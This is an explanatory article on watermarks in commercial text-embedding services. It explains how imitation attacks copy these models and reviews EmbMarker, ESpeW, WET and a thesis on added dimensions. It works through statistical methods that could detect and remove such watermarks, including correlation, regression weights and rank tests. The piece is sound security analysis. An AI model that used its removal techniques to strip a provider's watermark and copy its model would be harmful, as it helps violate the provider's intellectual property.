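# Can Attackers Find Hidden Watermarks in Embeddings by Analysing Their Dimensions?

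## What is an embedding watermark, and what can an attacker see of it?

A text embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each position in the list is a dimension. Software compares embeddings to search, group or classify documents. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Cohere sell embeddings through services that take in a text and return its embedding, which research papers call Embeddings-as-a-Service (EaaS). An embedding watermark is a hidden pattern that the provider of such a service adds to the embeddings it sells. If a customer trains a rival model on those embeddings, the pattern should appear in the rival model's output, where the provider can test for it.

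### Copying a model through its outputs

Shetty's (2025) master's thesis at the University of Melbourne, *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models*, uses a film review to explain the problem: "What a masterpiece!!! A must-watch, highly recommended." A sentiment classifier would return the label "positive", whereas an embedding service returns a vector such as [0.34, 0.17, …, 0.97], which the customer can feed into a classifier or a search index.

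Now suppose the customer wants to copy the service. The customer submits this review and tens of thousands of other texts, then trains a model to reproduce the embeddings that the service returns. Training reduces the average distance between the model's embeddings and the purchased ones. Once that distance is small, the model also produces usable embeddings for texts the customer never submitted, and the customer can open a cheaper service. This is an imitation attack, also known as model extraction or model stealing. The attacker needs only the access that any customer has.

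The attack is cheap. Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024), in *Can't Hide Behind the API*, copied the flagship embedding models of OpenAI and Cohere for under $300, using up to 8.7 million texts and BERT, a small, freely available language model. Of this, the embeddings cost about $88 at OpenAI's prices and $68 at Cohere's. The copies were good but did not match the originals. On a standard collection of search tasks, with the copy handling both the queries and the documents, Cohere's model scored 52.8 out of 100 and its better copy 47.1. For OpenAI's model, the score fell from 52.5 to 46.7.

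### What the watermark has to do

Some older methods watermark a model by hiding a pattern in its weights. These methods don't help embedding services, because the attacker never receives the weights, and the provider can usually access a suspected rival's model only through its public interface. *Are You Copying My Model?* (Peng, Yi et al., 2023) made this point and introduced EmbMarker, the first watermark for embedding services. The watermark has to be in the embeddings themselves and regular enough for the attacker's model to learn it.

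The watermark also has to leave the embeddings useful. Providers find it hard to tell attackers from honest customers, so they must send everyone the same altered numbers, and any damage the watermark does affects honest customers too. It also has to stay hidden, since an attacker who finds it may be able to remove it before training. Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *From Essence to Defense*, add that the watermark should vary from one embedding to the next, which makes it harder to remove from all of them at once.

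The demands for learnability and secrecy conflict because a pattern that a copying model can learn can also, in principle, be found by an analyst. Peng and colleagues compared EmbMarker with an earlier method that marks only texts containing one rare word. That word appeared rarely or never in the texts the attacker submitted, and the copies did not inherit the mark on any of four datasets. EmbMarker uses twenty moderately common words, and its mark did pass into the copies. But when the researchers chose more frequent words, or marked each affected text more strongly, the watermarked embeddings began to stand out in simple plots.

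Designers have tried four places for it:

- The provider can lengthen the vector with added dimensions that carry only watermark values, which was Shetty's initial idea.
- EmbMarker gives marked embeddings a shared direction by blending one secret vector, the target embedding, into the embedding of any text that contains a secret trigger word.
- ESpeW, a scheme from Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust and Minimally Invasive Watermarking for EaaS*, overwrites a subset of positions that changes with the text, namely those whose values lie closest to zero.
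- WET, the design on which Shetty settled, transforms the whole vector by multiplying every embedding by a secret matrix.

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service*, instead group schemes by mechanism: those that rely on trigger words, those that transform every embedding, and those that mark a text when its embedding falls in a chosen semantic region. The two classifications overlap only partly. For example, EmbMarker and ESpeW both rely on trigger words but leave very different traces in the embedding values.

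### Detecting, locating and removing

After the queries, an attacker has a table with one row per text and one column per dimension. In a typical experiment, the table has tens of thousands of rows and 1,536 columns. The attacker can use it for three tasks.

Detecting a watermark means establishing that the table contains one. An attacker who only detects it might buy from another provider, but would not know which parts of the table to clean. Locating the watermark means finding which rows or columns carry it. With a trigger-word scheme, the attacker needs to find which texts received altered embeddings. With added dimensions, every row may carry the mark, and the attacker needs to know which columns to delete. A shared direction is not confined to a single column, so the attacker has to look for a combination of columns.

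An attacker removes or evades a watermark by producing a copy that the provider's test does not flag. The attack counts only if the copy is still useful. Shetty calls an attack successful when the embeddings still perform well but the verification performs poorly. Sharma (2026), in *HaloMark*, sets a numerical limit using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point the same way (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle). By default, a cleaned embedding must keep a similarity of at least 0.95 with the original, and an attack that pushes it below that is treated as having destroyed the embedding's usefulness.

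An attacker need not do these tasks in order. Rewording every text before submitting it may remove the trigger words, which would let the attacker evade the watermark without detecting it. If a provider announced that it watermarks its embeddings, the attacker would know a watermark exists, but locating it would be as hard as before.

The attacker also cannot check whether a cleaned copy would pass the provider's test, because that requires the provider's secrets, such as the trigger words and the target embedding. Wang and colleagues insist on keeping the target embedding private for this reason. Sharma assumes that untrusted parties cannot query the test, since they could in principle learn where the watermark lies from repeated yes-or-no answers.

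### Three levels of attacker knowledge

At the lowest level, the attacker has only watermarked embeddings and the texts that produced them. Peng and colleagues define the imitation attack in this basic setting, where the attacker can make many queries but does not know the provider's architecture, training data or algorithms. The attacker can still measure how closely any two columns rise and fall together, and can compute the principal components, which are the directions along which the rows vary most. If the texts come with labels, such as spam or not spam, the attacker can also train a predictor and see how much weight each column receives. "Watermarked embeddings only" is a slightly loose name for trigger-word schemes, because the embedding of a text without a trigger word comes back unaltered. The attacker then has a mixture of altered and original embeddings without knowing which is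 which.

At the next level, the attacker adds a surrogate model, another embedding model that shows what unaltered embeddings look like. *WARDEN* (Shetty, Teng and colleagues, 2024) used Sentence-BERT, a freely available model, as the surrogate. The attacker can compare how similar two texts are in each model, but not individual columns, because column 12 of one model does not correspond to column 12 of another. If the service places two texts close together and the surrogate places them far apart, a watermark in both of the service's embeddings may have pulled them together. Models without watermarks also disagree about some texts, so a disagreement makes the texts suspect but does not prove they are watermarked.

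The strongest attacker in this scheme has known pairs, meaning the original and the watermarked embedding of the same text. Subtracting one from the other gives the provider's alteration, and with many pairs the attacker can see what the alterations have in common or train a network to undo them. Sharma assumes the attacker has many pairs made under one secret key and knows the full watermarking algorithm. Sharma notes that EmbMarker, ESpeW, WET and WARDEN (a version of EmbMarker with several target embeddings) do not target this attacker. If they fail against it, they have not fallen short of what their designers promised.

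It is less clear how an attacker would get such pairs, because the provider has no reason to hand out originals. One route is a leak. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) describes stored embeddings as exposed in databases, memory caches, traffic between services and compromised storage. If some leaked vectors predate the watermark and the underlying model has not changed, the attacker only has to submit the same texts again to get the watermarked versions, provided the leak includes the texts or the attacker can reconstruct them. A customer who had bought embeddings both before and after the provider added the watermark would not need a leak.

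### The usual test bench

Most of the experiments on these watermarks share one set-up, which goes back to Peng and colleagues. The provider's model is OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, which returns 1,536 dimensions. OpenAI plays no part in the watermarking: the researchers take the embeddings that its service returns as the originals and alter them afterwards. The attacker's model is BERT with a two-layer network on top, trained to minimise the squared difference between its output and the watermarked embeddings. The texts come from four public datasets, with the sizes that Shetty gives:

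| Dataset | Texts | Task | Classes | Training texts | Test texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | Sentences about films | Positive or negative | 2 | 67,349 | 872 |
| MIND | News headlines | Topic | 18 | 97,791 | 32,592 |
| AG News | News descriptions | Topic | 4 | 120,000 | 7,600 |
| Enron | Email subject lines | Spam or not | 2 | 31,716 | 2,000 |

Verification is the provider's test of whether a suspect model has inherited the watermark. For EmbMarker, the provider sends the suspect service two sets of short texts, one made of trigger words and one of other words. It then computes the cosine similarity between each returned embedding and the secret target embedding. A copy that has learned the watermark should place the trigger texts closer to the target than the other texts. Schemes without trigger words form the two sets differently, but researchers generally compare them using the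 same few measures.

The difference in cosine similarity, written Δcos, is the average similarity in the trigger set minus the average in the other set. It ranges from −2 to 2, and papers usually report it as a percentage. On SST2, Peng and colleagues measured 4.07% for copies trained on watermarked embeddings and −0.07% for copies trained on the originals. Many papers also report the difference in squared distance. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2cos, so this difference equals −2Δcos and adds no independent evidence.

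AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the similarities separate the two sets. It is the probability that a randomly chosen trigger text scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. An AUC of 100% means perfect separation, and 50% is no better than guessing.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the whole distributions of similarities in the two sets by measuring the largest gap between their cumulative curves. Its p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution, so a low p-value is evidence against the suspect. Even a small Δcos can produce a low p-value if the shift is consistent. The Δcos of 4.07% on SST2, for example, came with a p-value below 0.00001.

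Researchers disagree about how low a p-value must be to assert infringement. Peng and colleagues propose a threshold of 0.005, while Chen and colleagues accept anything below 0.05. For copies trained on unwatermarked AG News and Enron embeddings, Peng and colleagues report p-values only as "above 0.03". The 0.005 threshold would clear these innocent models, but the 0.05 threshold could lead to a false accusation, since their p-values could be between 0.03 and 0.05.

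The researchers measure usefulness separately, by classifier accuracy. They train a small network to predict each text's class from its embedding, then calculate the share of test texts it classifies correctly. On SST2, accuracy was only slightly lower with EmbMarker, at 93.55% compared with 93.76% for the original embeddings.

Accuracy can stay high even when the embeddings change a lot, though, because the classifier is trained anew on whatever embeddings it receives. Chen and colleagues found that WET's embeddings on SST2 had a cosine similarity of only 0.01 with the originals, yet accuracy fell by less than a third of a percentage point, to 93.27%. A customer who mixed old and new embeddings in a single search index would have noticed a much larger effect. Classifying film reviews as positive or negative is also easier than finding the right passage among millions, which is the kind of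 task Tamber and colleagues tested. Their attack also used millions of texts, compared with at most 120,000 in the benchmark tests.

The provider's model is also old. Text-embedding-ada-002 dates from 2022, and OpenAI has since released text-embedding-3-small and text-embedding-3-large, but Chen and colleagues were still using ada-002 in 2026, with BERT and the same four datasets. The larger of the new models returns 3,072 dimensions. Tamber and colleagues note that OpenAI trained it so that customers can shorten a vector by cutting numbers off its end with limited loss. Its early positions therefore presumably carry more of the meaning than its late ones, which would change what an analysis of individual dimensions finds even without a watermark. Sharma tested one watermark design on eleven embedding models and found that it worked on some and failed on others, so results from ada-002 alone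 may not apply to the services companies sell today.

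## How can correlation and importance analysis pick out watermark dimensions?

If a provider adds dimensions to its embeddings and computes them from the original ones by a fixed rule, a copying model can learn the rule. The rule also makes the added dimensions depend on the original ones, and an attacker can look for this dependence in purchased embeddings without having clean embeddings for comparison. The attacker can compare dimensions in pairs, measure how much each one contributes to a prediction, or test them all together. Shetty used the first two analyses to check whether added dimensions were hidden.

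### Comparing columns in pairs

Pearson's coefficient measures how closely two columns follow a straight-line relationship. For columns x and y, with averages x̄ and ȳ and one value per text, it is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

The correlation r lies between −1 and 1. At 1 the two columns rise together along an exact straight line, and at −1 one falls along an exact straight line as the other rises. A value of 0 means no straight-line relationship, though there may be a curved one. Adding a constant to a column or multiplying it by a positive number leaves r unchanged, so a provider can't hide a dimension by shifting or shrinking its values.

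To compare all the columns, the attacker first standardizes each one by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. The attacker then multiplies the transpose of this table by the table itself and divides by the number of texts. The result is a square grid whose entry in row i and column j is the correlation between dimensions i and j. For 1,536 dimensions, the grid holds 1,178,880 distinct pairs. The attacker lists the pairs whose absolute correlation exceeds a threshold, which Shetty set at 0.4.

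Small samples produce some correlations by chance. If the columns were unrelated and their values followed a bell curve, about 40 of those pairs would exceed 0.4 in a sample of 100 texts. With 200 texts, the chance of any pair doing so would be about 1 in 200. An attacker with tens of thousands of embeddings can therefore ignore sampling noise at this threshold, and false alarms come from real correlations between the original dimensions.

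### Redundant features

Shetty points to an older line of work as a reason why such an analysis might succeed. Hall (1999), in *Correlation-based Feature Selection for Machine Learning*, wanted to help classifiers by discarding columns they did not need. Hall's hypothesis was that a good set of features contains features that correlate strongly with the class but not with each other. To score a set, Hall borrowed a formula from psychological testing, where it predicts how well the sum of several tests will match an outside outcome:

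r_zc = k · r_zi / √(k + k(k − 1) · r_ii)

Here k is the number of features in the set, r_zi is their average correlation with the outcome, and r_ii is their average correlation with each other. The score rises when the features predict the outcome and falls when they repeat one another. On real datasets, the method typically discarded well over half the features, and in most cases the classifiers did as well or better without them.

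Hall's thesis measured correlation between categories, after dividing continuous values into ranges. Hall's later paper, *Correlation-based Feature Selection for Discrete and Numeric Class Machine Learning*, applied the approach to continuous problems as well. An attacker can use the same idea to look for watermarks, because a column that merely repeats the others may be one.

The thesis describes redundancy in two ways. In one passage, a feature is redundant if it correlates highly with one or more other features. In another, a feature is redundant if its value depends on the values of other features, regardless of class. A watermark dimension computed from 25 original dimensions meets the second description but may not meet the first, because it may not correlate highly with any one of the 25.

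### How many source dimensions does it take to hide one?

Suppose the provider computes a planted dimension p as a weighted sum of k original dimensions, p = a₁x₁ + … + aₖxₖ, and that these originals are uncorrelated. If sᵢ is the standard deviation of xᵢ, the correlation between p and xᵢ is

rᵢ = aᵢsᵢ / √(a₁²s₁² + … + aₖ²sₖ²)

The squares of these k correlations add up to 1, so at least one square is 1/k or more, and that correlation has an absolute value of at least 1/√k. This is a calculation from the definition, not a published finding, but Hall's formula also gives 1/√k when the weights and spreads are equal and the outside outcome is one of the source dimensions.

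For example, take three source dimensions with equal spread and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The planted dimension's correlations with them are 0.81, 0.49 and 0.32. The largest is well above the minimum of 0.58 for k = 3. The provider hides the dimension best by giving every source the same influence, in which case all k correlations equal 1/√k:

| k | Smallest possible value of the largest correlation | Always reaches 0.4? |
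|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.71 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.41 | Yes |
| 7 | 0.38 | No |
| 10 | 0.32 | No |
| 25 | 0.20 | No |

A threshold of 0.4 therefore always detects a planted dimension with up to six uncorrelated sources. With seven or more, it detects the dimension only if the sources' influences are uneven. For example, if one of ten sources has twice the influence of each of the others, its correlation with the planted dimension is 0.55.

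Correlations between planted dimensions can also reveal them. If two planted dimensions are equally weighted sums of k sources and share m sources, their correlation is m/k. For example, if each has four sources and they share two, their correlation would be 0.5.

Real embedding dimensions correlate, which can help either the attacker or the provider. If every pair of sources had a correlation of 0.09, an equally weighted sum would correlate with each source at or above the 0.4 threshold up to k = 13. But a provider could get below the threshold even at k = 2 by choosing two dimensions with a correlation of −0.8. Much of their variation would cancel when added, so the sum would correlate with each at only 0.32, compared with 0.71 if they were uncorrelated.

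### Why importance weights are weak evidence

For labelled texts, Shetty's predictor is a linear regression, which predicts the label as a constant plus a weighted sum of the columns. Each column's weight is used as the importance of that dimension. The weights are comparable only if the columns are on a common scale, since multiplying a column by 100 divides its weight by 100 without changing any prediction.

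Planted dimensions cause a deeper problem. Suppose p = x₁ + x₂ + x₃, and the best prediction of the label is 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃. The same prediction can also take these forms:

- p + x₁, with no weight on x₂ or x₃
- 10p − 8x₁ − 9x₂ − 9x₃, with a large weight on every column

All three formulas agree on every text, so the data can't determine whether p has a weight of 0, 1 or 10. The weight it gets depends on how the software chooses between equally good solutions. A common rule is to choose the weights with the smallest sum of squares, which here gives p + x₁. The planted dimension then looks as important as x₁, while x₂ and x₃ look useless.

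Under that rule, the result also changes with the task. If the best prediction for another set of labels is 2x₁ − x₂ − x₃, the planted dimension receives a weight of exactly 0. The same column could therefore stand out when the attacker predicts spam but not when they predict sentiment. An unusual pattern of weights is a reason to look closer, but a normal pattern doesn't rule out a watermark in a column.

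Hall's review of earlier methods describes a similar case, a 1992 algorithm called RELIEF that weights each feature by how well it separates examples of different classes. RELIEF measures relevance but doesn't account for redundancy. Its inventors acknowledged that it would keep most of the features if most were relevant, even when a small number would do.

Another way to measure importance is to remove one dimension at a time and see how performance changes. Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) did this for six embedding models in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*. If a linear predictor were refitted after each removal, removing a planted dimension would make no difference, because the predictor could rebuild it from its sources. Removing any one source would make no difference either, because the predictor could rebuild it from the planted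 dimension and the remaining sources. Importance measured this way is well defined, but it is zero for the planted dimension and all its sources, so it can't tell them apart.

### Testing all the columns together

The attacker can avoid both the threshold and the labels by predicting each column from all the others. If a planted dimension is an exact weighted sum of originals, its R², the share of its variation that the other columns explain, is 1. Raising k from 3 to 300 spreads the influence over more sources, which weakens every pairwise correlation but leaves R² at 1.

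The same fact shows up in the rank of the table, which is the number of columns that remain after removing every column that is a weighted sum of the rest. Suppose a provider adds 64 such dimensions to 1,536 originals, none of which is a weighted sum of the others. The table then has 1,600 columns but a rank of only 1,536. Each planted dimension adds a column without raising the rank, so the attacker can work out how many there are without knowing k. Like the 1/√k bound, this follows from linear algebra, not from an experiment.

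Many services rescale each embedding to length 1, but this does not remove the linear relationship between dimensions. Rescaling multiplies every number in an embedding by the same factor, so if p = 0.5x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.2x₃ beforehand, the equation still holds afterwards. The factor differs from text to text, so pairwise correlations may change, but the rank of the embedding matrix does not.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the fit is never quite perfect. In a vector of length 1 with 1,536 dimensions, a typical value is about 0.026. Rounding to standard single precision changes it by about a billionth, so the error left after fitting a planted dimension is tens of millions of times smaller than the values. Even if the provider rounded everything to three decimal places, the error would usually be only a few per cent of a typical value.

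To test embeddings with 1,600 columns, the attacker needs more than 1,600 texts, and preferably several times as many. With fewer texts than columns, a regression can fit anything. For example, a table of 1,000 texts and 1,600 columns has a rank of at most 1,000, so every column appears to be a combination of the others. With 3,200 texts, the other columns would still seem to explain half the variation in a column of pure noise. With 32,000, they would seem to explain about 5%. The four benchmark datasets each have close to 32,000 training texts or more, so an attacker who has bought enough embeddings to copy the model already has enough for the test.

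The test shows which k + 1 dimensions are linearly dependent, but not which of them the provider added. The equation p = 0.5x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.2x₃ can be rearranged as x₁ = 2p − 0.6x₂ − 0.4x₃, and the attacker cannot tell from the data which version the provider used. Removing any one of the four columns restores full rank. When there are many planted dimensions, standard software also returns mixtures of the equations, and the attacker has to search for the ones with few terms. If a dimension appears in several of these short equations, that is a clue that it is an original, because a planted dimension computed only from originals appears in just one.

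An attacker who can't tell the planted columns from their sources could delete every tied column. If a provider chose three sources at random for each of 64 planted dimensions, about 245 of the 1,600 columns would be tied, or 15%. Deleting them might reduce performance only slightly, since Takeshita and colleagues found that removing half the dimensions at random reduced it by less than 10% on retrieval and classification tasks. With 25 sources per planted dimension (k = 25), about 1,060 columns would be tied, or two thirds of the embedding, and deleting them would do more damage.

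The perfect fit depends on an exact linear rule, so a provider could weaken this test by adding independent noise to the planted dimension. Noise with a tenth of the dimension's standard deviation lowers R² to 0.99, and noise with a third lowers it to 0.9. An ordinary dimension might also reach 0.9, since more than 1,500 others may carry much of the same information. But the noise also blurs the pattern the provider needs to recognise later. The provider could instead compute the values with a pseudo-random function, so that no weighted sum of the other columns predicts them. If the genuine columns predict one another well, however, a column with an R² near 0 could also stand out.

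### What ordinary embeddings look like under the same tests

Whether any of these signs is suspicious depends on how often it appears in embeddings without a watermark. Correlations between pairs of dimensions are usually weak. *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning* (Hua, Wang and colleagues, 2021) linked strong correlations to a training failure in which a model uses only part of its available space. The average absolute correlation has since become a standard check for this failure, as *Whitening Consistently Improves Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) explains. Takeshita and colleagues followed Hua's method on 10,000 Wikipedia paragraphs and found averages of about 0.09 for a T5-based model and 0.07 for a BERT-based one. Both figures fell slightly as the researchers trained the models to place similar sentences close together.

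An average this low can still leave many false alarms. An embedding with 768 dimensions has 294,528 pairs. If the correlations followed a bell curve centred on zero, about 115 pairs would exceed 0.4 with an average size of 0.09, but only one or two would with an average of 0.07. Lowering the threshold to 0.2, to catch planted dimensions with up to 25 sources, would raise these counts to about 22,000 and 6,700. The true numbers could be higher, because real correlations may have more extreme values than a bell curve. These estimates suggest that pairwise correlation works for small k but quickly becomes impractical as k grows.

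Some of the correlation comes from text length. *SPARTA* (2025) examined 790 texts in SONAR, an embedding model with 768 dimensions, and found one dimension whose correlation with the number of tokens, or word pieces, in the text was −0.956. Across 100 randomly chosen dimensions, the average correlation with length was 0.20 in absolute value. Two dimensions that each correlate with length at 0.7 would correlate with each other at 0.49 even if they had nothing else in common, which is enough to cross Shetty's threshold. An attacker can reduce this effect by submitting texts of similar length.

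Models also differ in how evenly they spread their variance. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) compared DeBERTa, a general language model, with two models trained to embed sentences. The first ten principal components held 66% of the variance in DeBERTa and 21–23% in the sentence models. If the dimensions have similar variances, the sentence models' share implies a typical correlation between dimensions of at least about 0.07, similar to the averages Takeshita and colleagues measured. *From Topology to Retrieval* (2025) found that longer embeddings tend to spread their variance less evenly, so results from short embeddings may understate the false alarms in long ones.

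A few dimensions stand out in almost every model. *BERT Busters* (2021) found two in the standard BERT model, numbers 308 and 381, with unusually large or small values. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found such outlier dimensions in the last layer of many modern language models and traced them to a habit of predicting frequent words by default. Embedding models often start from a language model and may inherit them. Takeshita and colleagues averaged the embeddings of many search queries and counted the dimensions more than three standard deviations from the norm. They also counted how many dimensions lowered average classification performance, in the sense that removing one of them alone improved the score:

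| Model | Dimensions | Outlier dimensions | Dimensions that lowered performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase-MiniLM | 384 | 2 | 182 |
| MPNet | 768 | 5 | 246 |
| Contriever | 768 | 3 | 398 |
| Sentence-T5 | 768 | 2 | 277 |
| E5-large | 1,024 | 1 | 430 |
| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 32 | 1,932 |

An attacker who deleted every outlier dimension would therefore remove some genuine ones. In five of the six models, deleting the outliers affected retrieval no more than deleting the same number of other dimensions. In E5-Mistral, it slightly improved the results.

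Outliers can cause false alarms in the pairwise test too. Suppose two columns have large, nearly constant values. When the service rescales each embedding to length 1, it multiplies both columns by the same factor, which varies from text to text. The columns then rise and fall together, even if they were unrelated before.

The size of the problem depends on the model. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured the share of total variance in the most variable dimension of each of nineteen models. It was 41% in GPT-2 and 0.3% in MPNet. If all 768 dimensions varied equally, each would hold 0.13%. Most models trained for embedding stayed below 1%, but E5-Mistral reached 2.6%, close to the 3.2% of the language model Mistral-7B. An attacker who ranked GPT-2's dimensions by variance would find an extreme one even if there were no watermark.

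Importance, however, is spread across many dimensions. In E5-large, removing any single dimension left the average classification score between about 0.7140 and 0.7146. Such small differences make it hard to tell an unimportant original dimension from a redundant planted one. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) found that keeping the first quarter of the dimensions reduced performance very little, and that less than 0.5% of them was nearly enough for classification and clustering. Many sets of dimensions can therefore support almost the same predictions, so regression weights may be unstable even in unwatermarked embeddings.

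Importance may be less evenly spread in models trained so that customers can shorten their vectors, such as OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) calls this Matryoshka training and lists Gemini Embedding and Qwen3-Embedding as other examples. In such a model, a planted dimension with a large weight near the end of the vector might be easier to notice. But the difference from other models may be small. In a preliminary comparison, Takeshita and colleagues found that shortened MPNet embeddings performed about equally well with and without this training.

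This kind of redundancy should not trigger the rank test, because a classifier may need only a few dimensions even when every column contains some variation that the others can't reproduce exactly. The rank test's false alarms come from the model's architecture. If a model computes 768 numbers internally and a final linear layer expands them to 1,536, the table has a rank of about 768 even without a watermark. An attacker who finds half the rank missing has probably found such a layer, but a shortfall of 64 is harder to explain that way.

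## Does mixing added dimensions among the original ones hide them?

Shetty concluded from a preliminary experiment that mixing added dimensions among the original ones does not hide them. The experiment takes up one section of a thesis that Shetty signed in October 2024 and that appeared in December 2025. Shetty left the original dimensions unchanged and inserted new ones, which the thesis calls hyperdimensions, at secret positions among them. The added values were computed from the embedding and did not depend on trigger words, so the watermark was meant to survive paraphrasing.

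### The precedent: dummy neurons

The idea came from an attack on a different kind of watermark. Yan, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation*, studied white-box watermarks, which an owner hides in a model's internal weights or activations and checks by inspecting the suspect model from the inside. The checking software expects certain weights in certain places. Yan and colleagues disrupted it with dummy neurons, which change the layout of the network but leave its output exactly the same. They built them in three ways:

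- NeuronZero adds neurons whose incoming or outgoing weights are all zero.
- NeuronClique adds a group of neurons with identical incoming weights and outgoing weights that sum to zero, so their effects cancel.
- NeuronSplit replaces one neuron with several that share its incoming weights and whose outgoing weights sum to those of the original.

They then shuffled the neurons and rescaled their weights to hide the dummy neurons they had added. All nine watermarks they tested failed, most of them with fewer than 5% dummy neurons added.

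The camouflage only partly worked. Standard anomaly detection found NeuronSplit neurons less easily than NeuronZero ones, but a defender who knew the method could remove every dummy neuron. In the first layer with dummy neurons, those from the same group have proportional incoming weights, so the defender can merge them and move on to the next layer. Removing the dummy neurons still didn't restore the watermarks, because the defender did not know how the attacker had rescaled the weights.

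In *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) later found the dummy neurons by running test inputs through the network and grouping neurons whose activations stayed proportional from one input to the next. After merging or deleting these groups, they recovered all nine watermarks on four image-recognition architectures. The method removed nothing from unattacked ResNet-18 models. The recovery figures rely on a comparison with the clean model. Without it, fallback scores stayed near 0.5 for most schemes, which is about the level of guessing. As in the earlier study, finding the dummy neurons was easier than undoing the damage.

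An embedding provider is in a weaker position than the attackers in these studies. Dummy neurons can still work after a defender finds them, but a customer who finds the added dimensions can delete them and train on clean embeddings, because the provider did not change the original dimensions. The customer's model also has to learn the added dimensions for the watermark to work, whereas no other model has to learn the dummy neurons.

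### Why the positions must stay fixed

Suppose the original embedding is [0.3, −0.2, 0.6, 0.1] and the provider inserts two added dimensions, at positions 2 and 5. The value at position 2 is the average of the first and third original values, 0.45. The value at position 5 is 0.7 times the second original value plus 0.3 times the fourth, or −0.11. The customer receives [0.3, **0.45**, −0.2, 0.6, **−0.11**, 0.1].

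Shetty inserts the added dimensions at the same positions for every text so that the embeddings remain useful. Cosine similarity multiplies numbers at the same position in two embeddings, so if the insertions moved from text to text, software would compare unrelated numbers. A model trained to copy the embeddings would have the same problem, because it learns to match each position separately.

Fixed positions also help the attacker, who can combine evidence from every text to find a position and then delete it from all the embeddings. ESpeW avoids this by choosing different positions for each text, which it can do because it overwrites existing values without shifting the rest. Wang and colleagues estimate that even choosing those positions at random would change the embeddings by only about 2% in cosine similarity.

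Mixing does not hide the vector's extra length. If a model is known to return 1,536 numbers and the service starts returning 1,600, customers will notice. A provider could avoid this by introducing the watermark together with a new model.

### Two ways to fill the added dimensions

Shetty tried two ways of computing the added values. The first uses a pseudo-random function, whose outputs look random but are always the same for the same input. The function takes the original dimensions as its input, or seed, so the provider can recompute the added values later. The second uses a secret matrix to make each added dimension a weighted sum of k original ones.

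Shetty found the pseudo-random values stealthier but called their transfer to a copied model "questionable". The weighted sums transferred better and made verification more reliable. The thesis gives no figures for this comparison, but the way copying models learn may explain the result.

A good pseudo-random function gives unrelated outputs for seeds that differ only slightly. Two reviews with almost the same meaning therefore get similar original values but unrelated added ones. A model trained to minimise squared error can't predict the added values for a new text, so it does best by returning their average every time. The added column in the copy would then be nearly constant and carry no watermark. If the provider computes the seed from the suspect's output during verification, it will also get a different seed, because the copy's original dimensions are slightly wrong. The provider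 could use its own embedding of the text as the seed instead, but the copy would still not have learned the added values.

Research on watermarked text supports this. Several text watermarks use the preceding words to seed a pseudo-random preference for certain next words, and a model trained on enough of the text may learn it. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that watermarks that distort the text less are harder to learn, though still learnable with enough training. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) found that models inherit the preference more strongly after word sequences that are common in the training data. For two schemes, the inherited watermark became undetectable, even in groups of a million tokens, once the window of seed words reached four. Because exact embeddings, unlike word sequences, almost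 never recur, a model copying embeddings has even less to learn from.

Weighted sums are much easier to learn. The copying model's last layer is usually linear. If training finds the weights for that layer that minimise squared error, the best weights for an added dimension such as 0.5x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.2x₃ are the same combination of the best weights for x₁, x₂ and x₃. The copy's dimensions then satisfy the provider's equation even if the copy is poor. This is a property of least squares that Shetty did not measure, and it holds only approximately if training stops early.

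To verify a suspect model, Shetty reverses the transformation using only the added dimensions and compares the result with the original embedding. A few dozen numbers can't determine 1,536 others, so the recovery is only partial, but it may be enough to detect the watermark. When Shetty tested WET by returning only 50 transformed dimensions, the difference in cosine similarity fell from about 90% to 10–12%, but the AUC remained 100%.

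### Why a learnable rule leaves a trace

These mechanisms put learnability and stealth in conflict. In Shetty's design, each vector the customer receives contains both the rule's inputs and its results, so a rule that is easier for the copy to learn is also easier to fit with a regression. Pseudo-random values are hard to predict, so regression doesn't detect them, but the copy doesn't learn them either.

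*Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (2026) uses a related method to make a watermark that a copied model will learn. Its scheme, TwinMark, writes the owner's key into the embeddings' second moments, which the copy is trained to reproduce. These are the averages of squares and products used to calculate variances and correlations. An attacker can calculate the same averages from purchased embeddings, but without clean embeddings for comparison, the attacker may find it hard to tell which averages the provider has altered.

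### The conflict over k

Shetty looked for a value of k that would hide the weighted sums, using plots of importance weights and correlations for SST2, the film-review dataset. With k below 5, the added and original dimensions had similar importance weights. With higher values, the added dimensions had larger weights and the original dimensions had weights close to zero. Based on the correlation plots, which used a threshold of 0.4, k should instead be above 5, because otherwise the added dimensions correlate strongly with the originals.

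| Test | k below 5 | k above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weights (Shetty) | Added and original dimensions look alike | Added dimensions stand out |
| Correlations (Shetty) | Added dimensions stand out | Correlations are weak enough |
| Rank test (calculation) | Exact dependence | Exact dependence |

No value of k passes both of Shetty's tests, and k = 5 lies outside both acceptable ranges. Shetty concluded that the method is detectable and moved on to WET.

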